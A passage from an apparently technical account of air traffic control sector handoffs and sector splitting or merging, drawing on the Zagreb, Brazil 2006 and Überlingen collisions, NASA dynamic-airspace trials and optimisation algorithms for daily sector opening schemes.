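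The DC-9 was at FL 260 in the middle sector, and its crew wanted to climb. Other traffic had taken FL 280 and FL 310, so the middle-sector controller offered FL 350, which needed Tasić's approval. Tasić was working the upper sector alone, because his colleague had gone to look for the controller due to relieve him, who was late. Tasić was too busy to respond to a wave. Another middle-sector controller, Gradimir Pelin, walked over with the DC-9's paper strip and, by his own account, pointed out the aircraft on Tasić's screen. They waited until the DC-9 had passed another flight, and Tasić agreed to the climb.

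The two sectors had coordinated to some extent. At 10:12:03 the DC-9's crew reported leaving FL 310. The middle-sector controller told them to call the upper sector and to stop sending their transponder code, which radar uses to label an aircraft. The upper sector would normally have assigned a new code at the first call. Until then the DC-9 was one of many unlabelled dots on the radar screen.

That call came two minutes later, at 10:14:04. The frequency may have been busy, or the crew may have delayed. Until then, nobody could talk to an aircraft that was climbing towards the Trident's level. Tasić asked for its height, heard 32,700 feet and told the crew, in Serbo-Croatian, to stop climbing. They replied that they would stay at precisely 33,000 feet, the Trident's level, and the two aircraft collided at 10:14:41. In a partly unintelligible passage of the recording, Tasić gave the Trident's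 level as 335, and if he believed that, it made sense to order the crew to stop below it.

The figures are inconclusive on whether his order turned a near miss into a collision, as is commonly thought. The DC-9 had climbed about 700 feet a minute since FL 310, and at that rate it would have been within about 150 feet of the Trident's level at impact even without the order. Its last two reports suggest a faster climb, which might have carried it a few hundred feet above the Trident. The two-minute gap mattered more, because if the crew had got through as soon as they left the middle sector, Tasić would have had over two and a half minutes to deal with the conflict instead of 37 seconds.

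A court sentenced Tasić to seven years in prison. He was freed in 1978 after other controllers petitioned for him. According to The Press' *New report on air disaster* (1982), a later committee of inquiry annulled the original official report, which had blamed him, and found fault with the centre and both crews. The committee criticised the DC-9's crew for not calling on the correct frequency after signing off from the old one, and the Trident's crew for not following the exchanges on theirs. The criticism of the Trident's crew has limited force, because they could have heard the DC-9 report its height over Zagreb in English only in the last 31 seconds, and the order to stop climbing was in a language they were unlikely to know.

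### Brazil, 2006

On 29 September 2006 a new Legacy business jet on its way to Manaus collided with a Gol Boeing 737 at FL 370 over the Amazon. All 154 people in the Boeing died, and the seven in the Legacy survived.

The Legacy's flight plan had it at FL 370 as far as Brasília, FL 360 beyond, and later FL 380. According to AINonline's *Brazil Cenipa report blames pilots, ATC in midair* (2008), the controller at the departure airport cleared the crew to Manaus at FL 370, and they took this as a change to the plan. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) agreed with their reading. From take-off, the pilots expected to stay at FL 370, but air traffic control expected them to descend at Brasília.

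A handoff could have exposed the difference. The *Final Report* (2008) by CENIPA, Brazil's accident investigation agency, found that the sector 5 controller had passed the Legacy to sector 7 early, while it was still in sector 5 and before it reached Brasília. He did not mention the planned descent to the sector 7 controller or the crew. At 18:51 GMT the sector 7 controller confirmed the Legacy at FL 370 in the last two-way radio contact before the collision.

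Near Brasília the software changed the level in the Legacy's label from 370 to 360 as a prompt to arrange the descent. But the same field held the last level a controller had authorised, so 360 could mean either "cleared to FL 360" or "due to go to FL 360". CENIPA found no clear explanation of this in the controllers' manual, though trainees learned it in their course. For seven minutes the label showed the aircraft's true level, 370, beside the 360, and the controller did not act on the difference. At 19:02 the transponder stopped transmitting, and the crew did not notice. The label then took its height from a less precise radar, with a letter Z to warn of the change, and the figure varied between 360 and 385.

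A relief controller took over at about 19:15, and his predecessor handed the Legacy over to him as being at FL 360. At 19:24 the relief controller typed 360 into its electronic flight strip, and the computer copied the figure to every later strip, including the one at the Amazonic centre, which controlled the airspace around Manaus. Without that entry, the later strips would have shown 380, and CENIPA thought the relief controller might then have questioned the crew about their climb.

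One controller was working sectors 7, 8 and 9 together. He first tried to call the Legacy's crew at 19:26, 35 minutes after the last contact, when the aircraft was 211 miles beyond Brasília. The crew were still on 125.05 MHz, whose antennas were sited to cover sector 9. The controller transmitted on six frequencies at once, but none of his first six calls got an answer. The crew could hear other pilots, so they had little reason to think they were out of touch, and they did not call until 19:48.

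The crew then tried 19 times to call the centre. Its recorder picked up two calls on 123.3 MHz and one on 133.05 MHz. Both frequencies belonged to sector 7, but neither was among the six selected at the controller's console. Three more calls probably went out on a frequency that appeared on the crew's chart but not on the official Brazilian one. At 19:53 the crew heard the controller telling them to contact the Amazonic centre. They did not catch the frequencies, and another aircraft's transmission blocked their request to repeat them.

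By then Brasília had told the Amazonic centre that the Legacy was at FL 360, without mentioning the lost transponder or the failed calls. The Amazonic controller had the Boeing on radar at FL 370. For the last three minutes his radar also showed the Legacy, as a dot with no reliable height. He and the controllers in Brasília had been expecting the Legacy to be 1,000 feet below the Boeing. CENIPA concluded that even if Brasília's screens had shown the Boeing's label, the controllers there would have seen no reason to act. The Legacy's silent transponder also kept the two aircraft's collision-warning systems from detecting the danger. The aircraft collided at 19:56:54.

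Air traffic control's share of the blame is disputed. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the NTSB objected that CENIPA acknowledged the control failures but did not analyse them enough or include them in its conclusions about the cause. CENIPA wrote at length about the crew, who flew for almost an hour without noticing that their transponder was off. The supervisors in Brasília refused interviews, and the investigators could only guess what the controllers had been thinking. The sequence of handoffs, entries and calls is much more certain, because most of it comes from recordings.

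### How much risk handoffs carry

Mogford (1995), a review of research for the FAA, lists inadequate coordination between sectors among the sources of controllers' errors, along with poor communication and mistakes of judgement. It does not give the share of errors due to each. Any such share would depend on how investigators classify errors, since they could count the Brazil case as a coordination error, a radio failure or a lapse by the crew.

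The FAA's New York simulation had about 24 late handoffs per run, or some 3,000 over its 128 runs, yet only one of the four losses of separation followed a handoff request that went wrong. So nearly all the late handoffs did no harm, at least in simulation. The count understates the danger, though, because the researchers left out conflicts with aircraft in unstaffed neighbouring sectors, where most of the harm from late handoffs would occur.

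In Welch's fitted model, handoffs make up less than a tenth of the work in most full sectors. That share is a poor guide to their share of the risk, because an error lasts much longer than the task that caused it. The sector 5 controller would have needed about five seconds to tell his colleague that the Legacy was due to descend at Brasília. The colleague's mistaken belief about its level persisted through a change of controller and a transfer to another centre, and was still uncorrected an hour later.

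A workload model can miss handoff errors, as an example with invented numbers shows. A sector that receives an aircraft every 75 seconds takes in 48 an hour, and at 3.2 seconds each, the handoffs take about two and a half minutes of that hour. If one handoff in 10,000 left the next team with a wrong level, the sector would receive such an error about once every 208 hours at that rate. The error would add no work until a conflict appeared. If managers then split the sector across the flow, every flight would go through one more handoff, and errors would rise in proportion to the number of handoffs.

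Welch's advice to software designers, that faster handoffs would help little, therefore applies only to capacity. A tool that reliably carries an agreed level to the next team might save only a few seconds per flight but still prevent accidents. It would need to show which figures a controller had confirmed and which the computer had filled in, because in Brazil the computer accurately passed on a level that was wrong.

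The same trade-off applies to splitting. Mogford reports a 1986 finding that 45 percent of supervisors in American centres thought sector configuration was a major reason controllers were handling more traffic than they should. Smaller sectors are the usual remedy, but the review cites a warning from Hopkin (1982) that they become counterproductive once the extra coordination outweighs the work they save. Hopkin was writing about workload, and counting errors at the boundary as well would make smaller sectors counterproductive sooner. But overloaded controllers also make errors, and none of these studies compares the two kinds of error.

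At Zagreb, the DC-9 climbed across a sector boundary at 31,000 feet because no useful level was free below it, and the upper-sector controller had too much to do and was working alone. A colleague at his console could have taken Pelin's request, kept the DC-9's strip in view and noticed, during the two minutes of silence, that its crew had not called.

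## Combining and splitting positions during a shift

An ordinary handoff moves one aircraft between two teams that already know their traffic. When a supervisor splits a sector, perhaps half of its aircraft change teams within a few minutes, and one of the teams has only just sat down. Combining the sectors again moves those aircraft back. Centres split and combine sectors every day as traffic rises and falls, and each sets out the steps in its own operations manual.

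### Opening a sector

Supervisors usually rely on forecasts to decide when to combine or split positions. According to Payne, displays at American centres show each sector's expected demand up to four hours ahead. SKYbrary gives two typical thresholds for a split: traffic expected to exceed 90 percent of the sector's capacity, or more than about 20 aircraft expected on the frequency at once. Supervisors may also open a sector because thunderstorms are coming, many aircraft will be climbing from or descending to nearby airports, or engineers are testing new equipment.

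These are examples of local rules, and a unit cannot simply copy another's numbers, because a sector that can safely hold only 18 aircraft would be overloaded before it reached 20. The two thresholds also measure different things. Declared capacity is based on the number of aircraft that enter a sector in an hour, while the figure of 20 is the number on the frequency at one moment, including any that have called in before reaching the boundary.

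Once the supervisor has decided to split the sector, the new team takes a free position, checks that its radar and radios work, and tells the neighbouring sectors that it is opening. The team that has been working the whole sector then briefs the new team on conflicts, agreements with other sectors, pilots' requests and the weather. Finally, as Payne described at the ICAO workshop, the current controller tells the pilots in the new sector's airspace to change frequency and hands their aircraft over by computer.

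The briefing has to include whatever the labels leave out, and an error in it can last a long time, as it did in Brazil when one controller gave another the wrong level for the Legacy. A split makes the briefing harder than an ordinary change of controller because the old team has to divide its plans in two. Two aircraft that one person was keeping apart may end up on opposite sides of the new boundary, each with a different controller.

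SKYbrary warns that a hurried briefing can leave a conflict unnoticed until late. It also advises controllers to pause between frequency changes, because a rapid series can block the frequency or send a pilot to the wrong one.

### Closing a sector

Before merging two sectors, the supervisor needs to expect traffic to stay low, typically below 90 percent of the merged sector's capacity. That capacity is less than the sum of the two separate capacities. The supervisor also waits until controllers have resolved most conflicts. In the United States, the supervisor picks one sector to stay active, and its controller takes over the aircraft in the others.

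The team closing its sector tells the neighbouring controllers and briefs the team that is staying. Someone then usually listens to the closed frequency for at least half an hour in case a neighbouring controller sends a pilot there out of habit.

If traffic hovers around the threshold, a supervisor who followed it strictly would repeatedly open and close the same sector, with a new briefing and another round of frequency changes each time. SKYbrary therefore advises merging sectors only when they are unlikely to be needed separately for at least 30 to 40 minutes. But if sectors stay open too long, controllers may have to work three or four hours without a break, and those with too little traffic tend to make slips.

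Sometimes the supervisor keeps the same number of sectors but regroups the airspace, for example by replacing two low sectors and one high one with three stacked layers when more overflights are expected. This requires no extra team, but several teams have to build a new mental picture of their traffic at once. For a few minutes, some of them control aircraft well outside their new sectors.

### Why a split has to start before the peak

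Splitting a sector adds to the busy team's work before reducing it. The 2007 equation gives a rough idea of how long the team needs to fit in the extra work. In the equation's example sector, flights stay 20 minutes. If the sector has 16 aircraft, briefing the new team takes two minutes, and eight aircraft each need a nine-second call to change frequency, the split adds 192 seconds of work. The team is already busy 79 percent of the time, so it needs about 15 minutes to fit that work in.

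| Aircraft when the split begins | Time the team is already busy | Work the split adds | Time needed to fit it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 55% | 174 seconds | 6 minutes |
| 16 | 79% | 192 seconds | 15 minutes |
| 18 | 93% | 201 seconds | 46 minutes |

SKYbrary advises opening a sector 10 to 20 minutes before traffic increases, which is consistent with the middle row. In practice, a team with 18 aircraft would shorten the briefing or put off scanning and planning rather than take 46 minutes, and the new team would start work at the peak with a poor understanding of the traffic. A planner controller can save time by briefing the new team while the executive talks to pilots, but the planner is not checking the next arrivals during the briefing.

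Starting much earlier doesn't solve the problem, because forecasts are less reliable further ahead. The supervisor would more often bring controllers back from a break for a peak that never came.

### Controllers working with moving boundaries

*A Human-in-the Loop Exploration of the Dynamic Airspace Configuration Concept*, by Homola, Lee and colleagues, describes a NASA test of how controllers cope when sector boundaries move while they are working. In May 2009, three serving supervisors and a recently retired controller each worked one of four high sectors of the Kansas City centre in a simulator. Traffic in two of the sectors rose to about 28 aircraft, above a limit of 22, while the other two had spare capacity. A supervisor could assign two retired controllers to help as planners.

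The boundaries stayed fixed in four of the 16 one-hour runs. In each of the other 12, they moved three times, following one of three algorithms that shifted progressively more airspace. Controllers saw the new boundaries three minutes in advance and had to hand off the affected aircraft in that time.

| Average per run | Fixed | Small changes | Medium changes | Large changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
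| Minutes above the limit | 14.6 | 11.3 | 10.5 | 8.5 |
| Handoffs | 476 | 500 | 514 | 522 |
| Aircraft in a sector before its team had accepted them | 104 | 152 | 156 | 220 |
| Workload (1 to 7) | 4.4 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Acceptability (1 to 7) | | 6.7 | 6.0 | 4.5 |

Moving the boundaries spread the aircraft more evenly but made the controllers busier on average. Small changes cut the time above the limit by more than half as much as large changes did, and added less than half as much workload. That comparison is rough, because with so few runs only the differences between fixed boundaries and large changes were statistically significant. Losses of separation followed no clear pattern. There were five serious ones with medium changes and none with large changes, and Homola and colleagues traced them to other circumstances, including faults in the simulation.

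Jung, Lee and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of Dynamic Sector Boundary Changes on Air Traffic Controllers*, found that workload ratings in the minutes around a boundary change were 16.9 percent higher than at the same moments with fixed boundaries. Larger changes in a sector's volume meant more aircraft to hand off and higher ratings. Each additional ten percentage points of volume change added about 5 percent to the workload.

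Ratings were still 12.7 percent higher between changes, when the handoffs were over. They rose most when the new boundary ran closer to the points where traffic flows crossed, and when more flights spent less than a minute in a sector. The algorithms had balanced the number of aircraft but produced sectors that were harder to work. Because the same four controllers shared the traffic throughout, the experiment measured the burden of a change but not the relief that an extra team brings in a real split.

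By contrast, an earlier FAA simulation, *Interfacility Boundary Adjustment* (Hadley, Sollenberger and colleagues, 2000), found slightly lower workload ratings when boundaries moved, and no harm to performance. Its controllers had trained on the new boundaries and knew when the changes would come, whereas controllers in NASA's study had three minutes' notice of boundaries they had never seen. Preparation is a plausible reason for the difference, though the airspace and traffic also differed.

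In August 2010 NASA tested the concept again, this time with people choosing the boundaries (Lee, Brasil and colleagues, 2011, *Benefits and Feasibility of the Flexible Airspace Management Concept*). Four experienced supervisors and traffic managers dealt with storm-caused overloads in four or seven Kansas City sectors, while eight recently retired controllers worked the traffic. In half of the 12 runs, the planning team could only reroute aircraft. In the other half, it first picked one of eight prepared sets of boundaries and rerouted aircraft if sectors were still too full.

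When the team could move boundaries, it rerouted an average of 65 aircraft per run instead of 93, and the sectors held 8 percent more aircraft. Flights flew an average of 0.26 miles further than planned, compared with 2.05 miles when the team could only reroute, a saving of about 1,000 miles across the roughly 575 aircraft in a run. Of the separation losses that the researchers classified, five happened with fixed boundaries and two with moved ones, too few to show that either was safer.

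Controllers rated the procedure highly, but the conditions favoured it. Nearly all the traffic was in level flight above FL 340, and every aircraft could exchange text messages with controllers. The computer changed the pilots' frequencies automatically and pilots did not check in with the new sector, which removed most of the radio work that makes a real split slow. The planning team had also designed four of the eight sets of boundaries itself, by adjusting the algorithms' output.

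The team still objected that eight options were too many and that three would have been enough. The traffic managers felt they could not work out a good plan with less than half an hour's warning. Sometimes only one of two neighbouring groups of sectors needed new boundaries, so controllers in the other group would take on extra work for someone else's benefit. One supervisor worried about coordination between the groups, because controllers would not know the neighbouring airspace well and could not easily see each other's screens.

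After the 2009 trials, the NASA researchers recommended showing controllers the new boundaries about five minutes ahead instead of three, and normally changing several sectors no more than once an hour. They also recommended making the change in a lull, when controllers have fewer aircraft to hand off. Controllers already do this when they reconfigure sectors.

### A planning aid for supervisors

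American supervisors have had no tool made for weighing all this. They compared the forecast on one system with the staff list on another and worked out the rest themselves. NASA built a tablet program called OASIS to propose a two-hour plan for which sectors to combine or split, when to do so, and where to add a planner controller. Its algorithm weighed how evenly traffic was spread across the sectors against how many aircraft would have to be transferred between controllers.

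Lee, Mogford and colleagues tested the OASIS advisory tool in January 2013 with eight retired staff of the Cleveland centre (*An Evaluation of Operational Airspace Sectorization Integrated System (OASIS) Advisory Tool*). The participants planned for five sectors stacked in three layers, in four situations: a morning build-up, an evening decline, a workstation out of service, and a storm that pushed extra traffic into the area while few controllers were on shift. For each situation, they drew up a plan by hand, judged the program's plans, and then adjusted one of those plans as they saw fit.

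On a scale of 1 to 5 for acceptability, the participants gave their own plans an average of 4.1, the best of the program's plans 4.4, and their adjusted versions of the program's plans 4.3. Except when the workstation was out of service, the program's sectors matched the participants' own only about half of the time. The program also changed the sectors less often than they did. Seven of the eight participants said that it had suggested useful configurations they had not thought of.

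The comparison slightly favors the program. The participants always planned by hand first, so they had already seen each problem when they judged the program's plans. They also rated the best of up to three computer plans against a single plan of their own. Nobody worked the traffic under any of these plans, so the ratings reflect only what experienced people thought of untested schedules.

The factors that participants said the program ignored describe the supervisor's job well. It did not account for which controllers were qualified or skilled enough for a sector, who could be called back from a break, or the chance that turbulence might send many pilots to the same few levels. It counted aircraft but not the effort of steering them around weather. It also did not require relief briefings to be finished 15 minutes before traffic rose, or keep the planner in place until a split or merge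 was complete. A program could include some of these as rules. Participants also found several plans hard to compare, and the designers had estimated that a supervisor on the floor could use the tablet for only three or four minutes at a time.

### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter collided near Überlingen, Germany, in airspace controlled from Zurich. All 71 people on the two aircraft died. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's accident investigation bureau (BFU), found that managers at the Swiss air traffic control company had for years let one of the two night controllers rest when traffic was light while the other worked alone.

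The controller who stayed had to cover two workstations. He handled the Tupolev and the Boeing at one, and a delayed Airbus approaching Friedrichshafen at the other, on a different frequency. (The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* describes him as working at a single workstation, but BFU criticised the company for leaving open workstations without staff.) Technicians were also working on the centre's systems that night. The radar was in a fallback mode without its usual visual conflict warning, and the main telephone lines were out of service. He could not reach the Friedrichshafen tower about the Airbus, and controllers in Karlsruhe who saw the conflict developing could not reach him.

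At 21:26:36 GMT the controller approved the Boeing's climb to FL 360, which it reached at 21:29:50. The Tupolev was at the same level on a crossing track, and for the next five minutes neither aircraft changed height. When he saw the danger and told the Tupolev's crew to descend, it was too late to keep the aircraft the required distance apart. At 21:34:56 the Boeing's collision-warning system also issued an instruction to descend. The Tupolev's system issued an instruction to climb, but its crew followed the controller's instruction. The Boeing's crew reported their descent 13 seconds before the collision, which happened at 21:35:32 at 34,890 feet.

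According to the BFU, the immediate causes were that the controller noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev's crew descended against the warning system's advice. The systemic causes included the staffing of the night shift and incomplete, contradictory international rules about what crews should do when the system's advice conflicts with a controller's instructions.

Combining the positions helps to explain the first immediate cause, because it left nobody to watch the upper airspace while the controller dealt with the Airbus. It doesn't explain the second, because the aircraft would probably still have missed each other after his late instruction if the Tupolev had climbed. The maintenance was a separate failure that prevented the warning and the telephone call that could have drawn his attention back in time. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted three managers and the leader of the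 maintenance project. It acquitted four others, including the controller who had been on break, partly because working alone in light traffic was common practice.

The traffic justified the merge by the usual criteria. The two aircraft were the only ones in that upper sector, according to *Tu154M and B757, midair collision, near Überlingen, Lake Constance, Germany, July 2002*, an account by RVS, a safety research group in Bielefeld. In the example sector, the 2007 equation would give two aircraft a workload of about 15 percent, far below any threshold for a split. But such thresholds measure the amount of work over a period, and the controller had trouble because he had to handle two tasks at different screens in the same few minutes.

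In a normal merge, one team has all the traffic in front of it, and the supervisor can reopen the sector if the work builds up. At Zurich, one person moved between two workstations while the colleague who could have taken one of them was resting. Even if the controller had called for help when the Airbus first became a problem, his colleague would have needed time to return and be briefed while the two aircraft closed on each other.

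## Computing an opening scheme

An opening scheme is a schedule of sector configurations for a whole day, with the staff each one needs. A supervisor deciding whether to split one sector compares a few options for the next hour, but planning an opening scheme means choosing a configuration for every period of the day. Each choice affects the next, because every change of sectors makes extra work. Researchers have been writing programs to compute opening schemes since at least 1995.

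### The problem as a sum of costs

The planner starts with a list of elementary sectors and a list of the groups that one team may work. Each group has to be in one piece, within reach of the team's radios and small enough to show clearly on a screen. A configuration is a set of permitted groups that covers every elementary sector exactly once. For each period, the planner also needs the number of teams available and a forecast of the workload in each group. The program then looks for the sequence of configurations with the lowest total cost:

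Total cost = sum over all periods of (a·O + b·K + h·X), with K no greater than M

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| O | Overload: each group's workload above its limit, added up over the groups | |
| K | Number of teams open | |
| X | 1 if the configuration differs from the one before, otherwise 0 | |
| M | Number of teams available | 3 |
| a | Cost of one aircraft above a limit | 2 |
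| b | Cost of one open team | 3 |
| h | Cost of one change | 5 |

The second term keeps idle positions closed. If two configurations both keep every team within its limit, the one with fewer teams costs less.

### A schedule worked by hand

Four elementary sectors, A, B, C and D, lie in a row from west to east, and one team may work any group of neighbours. A single sector can take 10 aircraft. By the square-root relation between volume and capacity, two together can take 14, three can take 17 and all four can take 20. Traffic moves east over three periods:

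| Aircraft | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 9 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Period 2 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Period 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 9 |

The row can be grouped in eight ways, and the limit of three teams rules out opening all four sectors separately. In period 1, the configuration A / BCD puts 9 aircraft in one sector and 14 in the other. Both are within their limits, so the cost is 6 points for two teams. With AB / CD, the western team would have 17 aircraft and a limit of 14, which adds 6 points for overload and makes 12. The other costs follow in the same way:

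| Configuration | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Total if kept throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD | 9 | 19 | 9 | 37 |
| A / BCD | 6 | 14 | 12 | 32 |
| AB / CD | 12 | 6 | 12 | 30 |
| ABC / D | 12 | 14 | 6 | 32 |
| A / B / CD | 9 | 9 | 15 | 33 |
| A / BC / D | 9 | 9 | 9 | 27 |
| AB / C / D | 15 | 9 | 9 | 33 |

The best configurations for the periods taken separately are A / BCD, then AB / CD, then ABC / D. They total 18 points, but the two changes add 10, making 28. Keeping A / BC / D throughout avoids both changes and totals 27, although it needs a third team and is not the best configuration in any period. If each change added less than 4.5 points, switching twice would give the lower total. With only two teams, A / BC / D would be impossible and the best plan would be to switch twice.

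A planner doesn't have to try all 343 sequences to find this. The planner can work forward, keeping only the lowest-scoring way of reaching each configuration. For example, the planner can have AB / CD in period 2 by using it from the start, for 12 + 6 = 18 points, or by switching from A / BCD, for 6 + 5 + 6 = 17. The planner can drop the first route, because any choice for period 3 adds the same number of points after either. This is a shortest-path problem, like finding the shortest route on a road map, and the step-by-step method of solving it is called dynamic programming.

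A greedy method, which takes the next step that adds the fewest points without looking further ahead, does slightly worse. It starts with A / BCD and changes in both later periods, because each change adds 11 points while staying would add 14 and then 12. Its total is 28.

### Searching millions of configurations

Real centres have far more than seven options. Gianazza (2019), in *Optimizing Successive Airspace Configurations with a Sequential A∗ Algorithm*, counted 583 valid configurations in the western zone of the Paris centre, 12 million in the eastern zone at Aix-en-Provence and 233 million at Brest.

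Gianazza's program uses a tree search to find the best configuration for a given moment. It takes the elementary sectors one at a time and either adds each to an existing group or starts a new group with it. The program abandons a partial configuration when no permitted group fits it, or when the lowest cost it could lead to is higher than that of the best complete configuration found so far.

Gianazza allowed only three kinds of change in any one minute. One team may split its sector in two, two teams may merge, or one may pass part of its airspace to another. The program searches the possible sequences of these changes over the next few minutes, takes the first step of the best one, and repeats the search a minute later. In its cost function, one aircraft over the limit outweighs 10,000 open teams, so the program will hardly ever allow an overload to save staff.

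Gianazza tested the search on radar recordings from the eastern zone at Aix for 254 days in 2018. He compared it with a greedy method and with a lower bound calculated as if any configuration could follow any other. The search produced less overload than the greedy method, and looking more than five or six minutes ahead did not reduce it further. When every sector had to stay open for at least five minutes, the greedy method did much worse, while the search with a horizon of six or seven minutes came close to the lower bound. Computing a single day could take more than 1,000 seconds.

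The program worked under easier conditions than a supervisor does. It had exact traffic data and no limit on the number of teams, and it could close a sector after five minutes, far sooner than SKYbrary advises. Gianazza also compared the program only with other algorithms, not with the sectors that controllers at Aix had opened on those days.

For this test he measured workload by counting aircraft, so that others could easily reproduce the results. He had earlier trained a neural network to estimate workload from six measurements: the sector's volume, the number of aircraft in it, the flow of flights entering over 15 minutes and over 60, their average vertical speed, and the number of crossing trajectories. The network learned from records of past sector operations, which reflect workload because supervisors split busy sectors and merge quiet ones. But if supervisors often split late because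 no controllers were free, a network trained on these records will treat a heavy load as normal.

De Cauwer, in *Science behind Dynamic Airspace Configuration*, describes a different use of machine learning at SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute. Researchers there have a formula for workload, but computing it for every possible sector takes too long. They compute it for random sectors and train a model to estimate the workload of the others. An optimiser then merges and splits sectors until the workloads are acceptable.

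Another way to reduce the search is to choose groups instead of whole configurations. The eastern zone at Aix has 12 million configurations but only 79 permitted groups. *A branch-and-price algorithm for Dynamic Sector Configuration* (Treimuth, Delahaye and Ngueveu, 2016) applies this idea to quiet periods such as the night, when the aim is a balanced grouping with as few teams as possible. A branch-and-price program starts with a small set of groups and calculates how much each elementary sector currently contributes to the total it is minimising. It then looks for a new group that would contribute less than its members do now, adds it to the set, and recalculates. At first the program may use fractions of groups, such as half of AB and half of BC. When no new group helps, it branches to rule out such mixtures until only whole groups remain.

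### A whole day at Madrid

Galeazzo, De Giovanni and colleagues (2024), in *An Integer Programming approach to Dynamic Airspace Configuration*, avoided the large search by starting from a prepared list of 166 configurations for part of the Madrid centre's airspace, each with two to ten sectors. Their program has a yes-or-no variable for each configuration in each five-minute period, and a standard solver finds the plan for the whole day that minimises overload first and the number of sectors second. A new configuration must stay in place for at least 20 minutes. Solving one day took less than eight seconds.

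They tested the program on five days in summer 2019 and compared the results with the plans that Madrid had used:

| | Computed plans | Plans used at Madrid |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of open sectors | 4.1 to 4.4 | 4.7 to 4.8 |
| Highest number of open sectors | 7 or 8 | 6 |
| Overload at the traffic observed | None | Some, when calculated from nominal traffic |

The computed plans open fewer sectors on average but one or two more at the peak. Centres staff for the peak, so the plans do not necessarily need fewer controllers. They change configuration 32 to 35 times a day, about every 43 minutes, and any configuration may follow any other. A real centre would have to rule out some of those changes because they would rearrange too much airspace at once. Galeazzo and colleagues had no data on the overload that controllers experienced under the old plans.

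With 10 percent more traffic at each day's main peak, overload appeared on three of the five days. With 30 percent more, it appeared on four days, and up to four sectors were overloaded at once. On one of these days the program went from ten sectors to eight while there was still an overload. None of the prepared configurations with more sectors would have helped, because their extra sectors were not where the traffic was.

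### What counts as a change

The worked example applies the same penalty to every change. In practice, a plain split disturbs controllers less than a change that moves airspace between two working teams, so the result depends on how heavily a program penalizes each.

Bedouet, Dubot and Basora (2016), in *Towards an Operational Sectorisation based on Deterministic and Stochastic Partitioning Algorithms*, built schedules for the Reims centre in north-eastern France. They listed all 180,315 configurations that could be made from the 79 sectors controllers there already used. For each period, they kept the configurations that best combined an even spread of traffic with few flights crossing between sectors. A randomised search then improved some of these by exchanging small blocks of airspace between sectors, and a second search tidied the resulting shapes. For this step they divided the airspace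 into 42 blocks instead of the usual 21.

Finally, a shortest-path program linked the periods. It measured each change by the traffic in the blocks that moved from one sector to another, but gave plain merges and splits no penalty. If the same rule applied to the worked example, the best schedule would be A / BCD, then A / BC / D, then ABC / D, with one split and one merge. It would total 21 points and need the third team only in the middle period. The steady schedule that was best under a flat penalty would total six points more.

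The Reims test covered one very busy day, 26 June 2015. The computed plan spread traffic 12.9 percent more evenly than the plan the centre had used and reduced crossings between sectors by 3.4 percent. It changed the sectors about as much as the centre's plan did, and far less than a plan that took the best-balanced configuration in every period. When Bedouet and colleagues replaced the flight plans with the routes that aircraft actually flew, the gain in balance was still 12 percent.

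Part of the gain probably came from the smaller blocks rather than the scheduling. In one configuration that the search improved, three of the six sectors were new to controllers. A fourth already existed, but controllers seldom used it because it was too large to see clearly on their displays. Bedouet and colleagues left it to later trials to determine whether controllers would accept such sectors and what training they would need.

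### Scheduling sectors, positions and workstations together

Unlike the Reims and Madrid programs, NASA's algorithm takes into account whether a team has one controller or two, and it also chooses which workstation each sector uses. Bloem, Drew and colleagues, in *Advisory Algorithm for Scheduling Open Sectors, Operating Positions, and Workstations*, designed it to plan about two hours ahead for one area of an American centre. The algorithm assigns no penalty to a lone controller while the sector holds between 30 and 65 percent of its Monitor Alert value, or to a pair between 50 and 90 percent. The penalty rises above and below these ranges. A pair with no aircraft incurs 2 points a minute, about as much as a pair at 104 percent of the Monitor Alert value.

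The charge for a change depends mostly on how many aircraft move. With the default settings, a sector with ten aircraft gives these charges:

| Change | Charge |
|---|---|
| Remove the planner | 3.0 |
| Add a planner | 6.5 |
| Split the sector and move five aircraft to a new workstation | 14.5 |
| Move five aircraft to a team that already has ten | 19.5 |

So NASA's algorithm also treats a split as easier than moving airspace between two busy teams, but it still penalizes the split. It multiplies the penalties for both changes by five before adding them to the traffic penalty. If a pair is working at 110 percent of the limit, which adds 4 points a minute, a split that brings both halves into the range with no penalty lowers the total after about 18 minutes.

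The relative size of the penalties came largely from a survey sent to nine experienced people, five of whom replied. Bloem and colleagues based the factor of five on how supervisors at the Cleveland centre behaved. They ran the algorithm with 21 factors on 38 working days in late 2011 and chose the one whose balance between overload and change came closest to the supervisors'. On some days the match was perfect, and on others the penalties differed a lot.

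An area with five sectors had 173 configurations, counting staffing and workstations. Over 24 five-minute periods, the program has to compare roughly 718,000 possible changes between configurations, which an ordinary computer can do quickly by dynamic programming.

Bloem and colleagues tested the algorithm on two invented situations with known answers. In both, an eighth controller became available for an area that had seven, and could either work as a planner on a combined sector or take over half of it. In the first, traffic was about to rise well above the combined sector's limit, and the algorithm split the sector during a lull ten minutes before the peak. In the second, a pair could handle the traffic, and the algorithm added a planner, also during a lull. These results show that the algorithm can distinguish the two cases, but not that it would do better than a supervisor. The closest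 evidence on that is that retired Cleveland staff gave good ratings to the plans from NASA's OASIS tablet.

### Forecasts

A schedule depends on its traffic forecast, and one with more changes is more sensitive to forecast errors. Suppose the traffic in the worked example runs one period late. The schedule that picks the best configuration for each period separately would put 17 aircraft in AB, which can take 14, and then 21 in ABC, which can take 17. The steady schedule would still have no overload. A supervisor who saw the delay in time would postpone the changes, so centres can't treat a whole-day opening scheme as fixed. Bloem and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone would use their algorithm for more than three hours ahead.

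Even a correct average hides short peaks. In period 2 of the example, AB / CD gives each team exactly 14 aircraft, so the formula counts no overload. If the numbers vary as Wangnick found they do in most Maastricht sectors, each team would be above its limit about 43 percent of the time, and its excess would average 1.5 aircraft over the whole period. That would add about 6 points and double the cost of the configuration. Programs that rely on averages tend to choose such configurations because they seem to make full use of each team.

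Coarse data have a similar effect. When Galeazzo and colleagues gave their program traffic counts for every 20 minutes instead of every five, it produced plans that appeared to have no overload, but all of them had some when checked against the five-minute counts.

### What supervisors know

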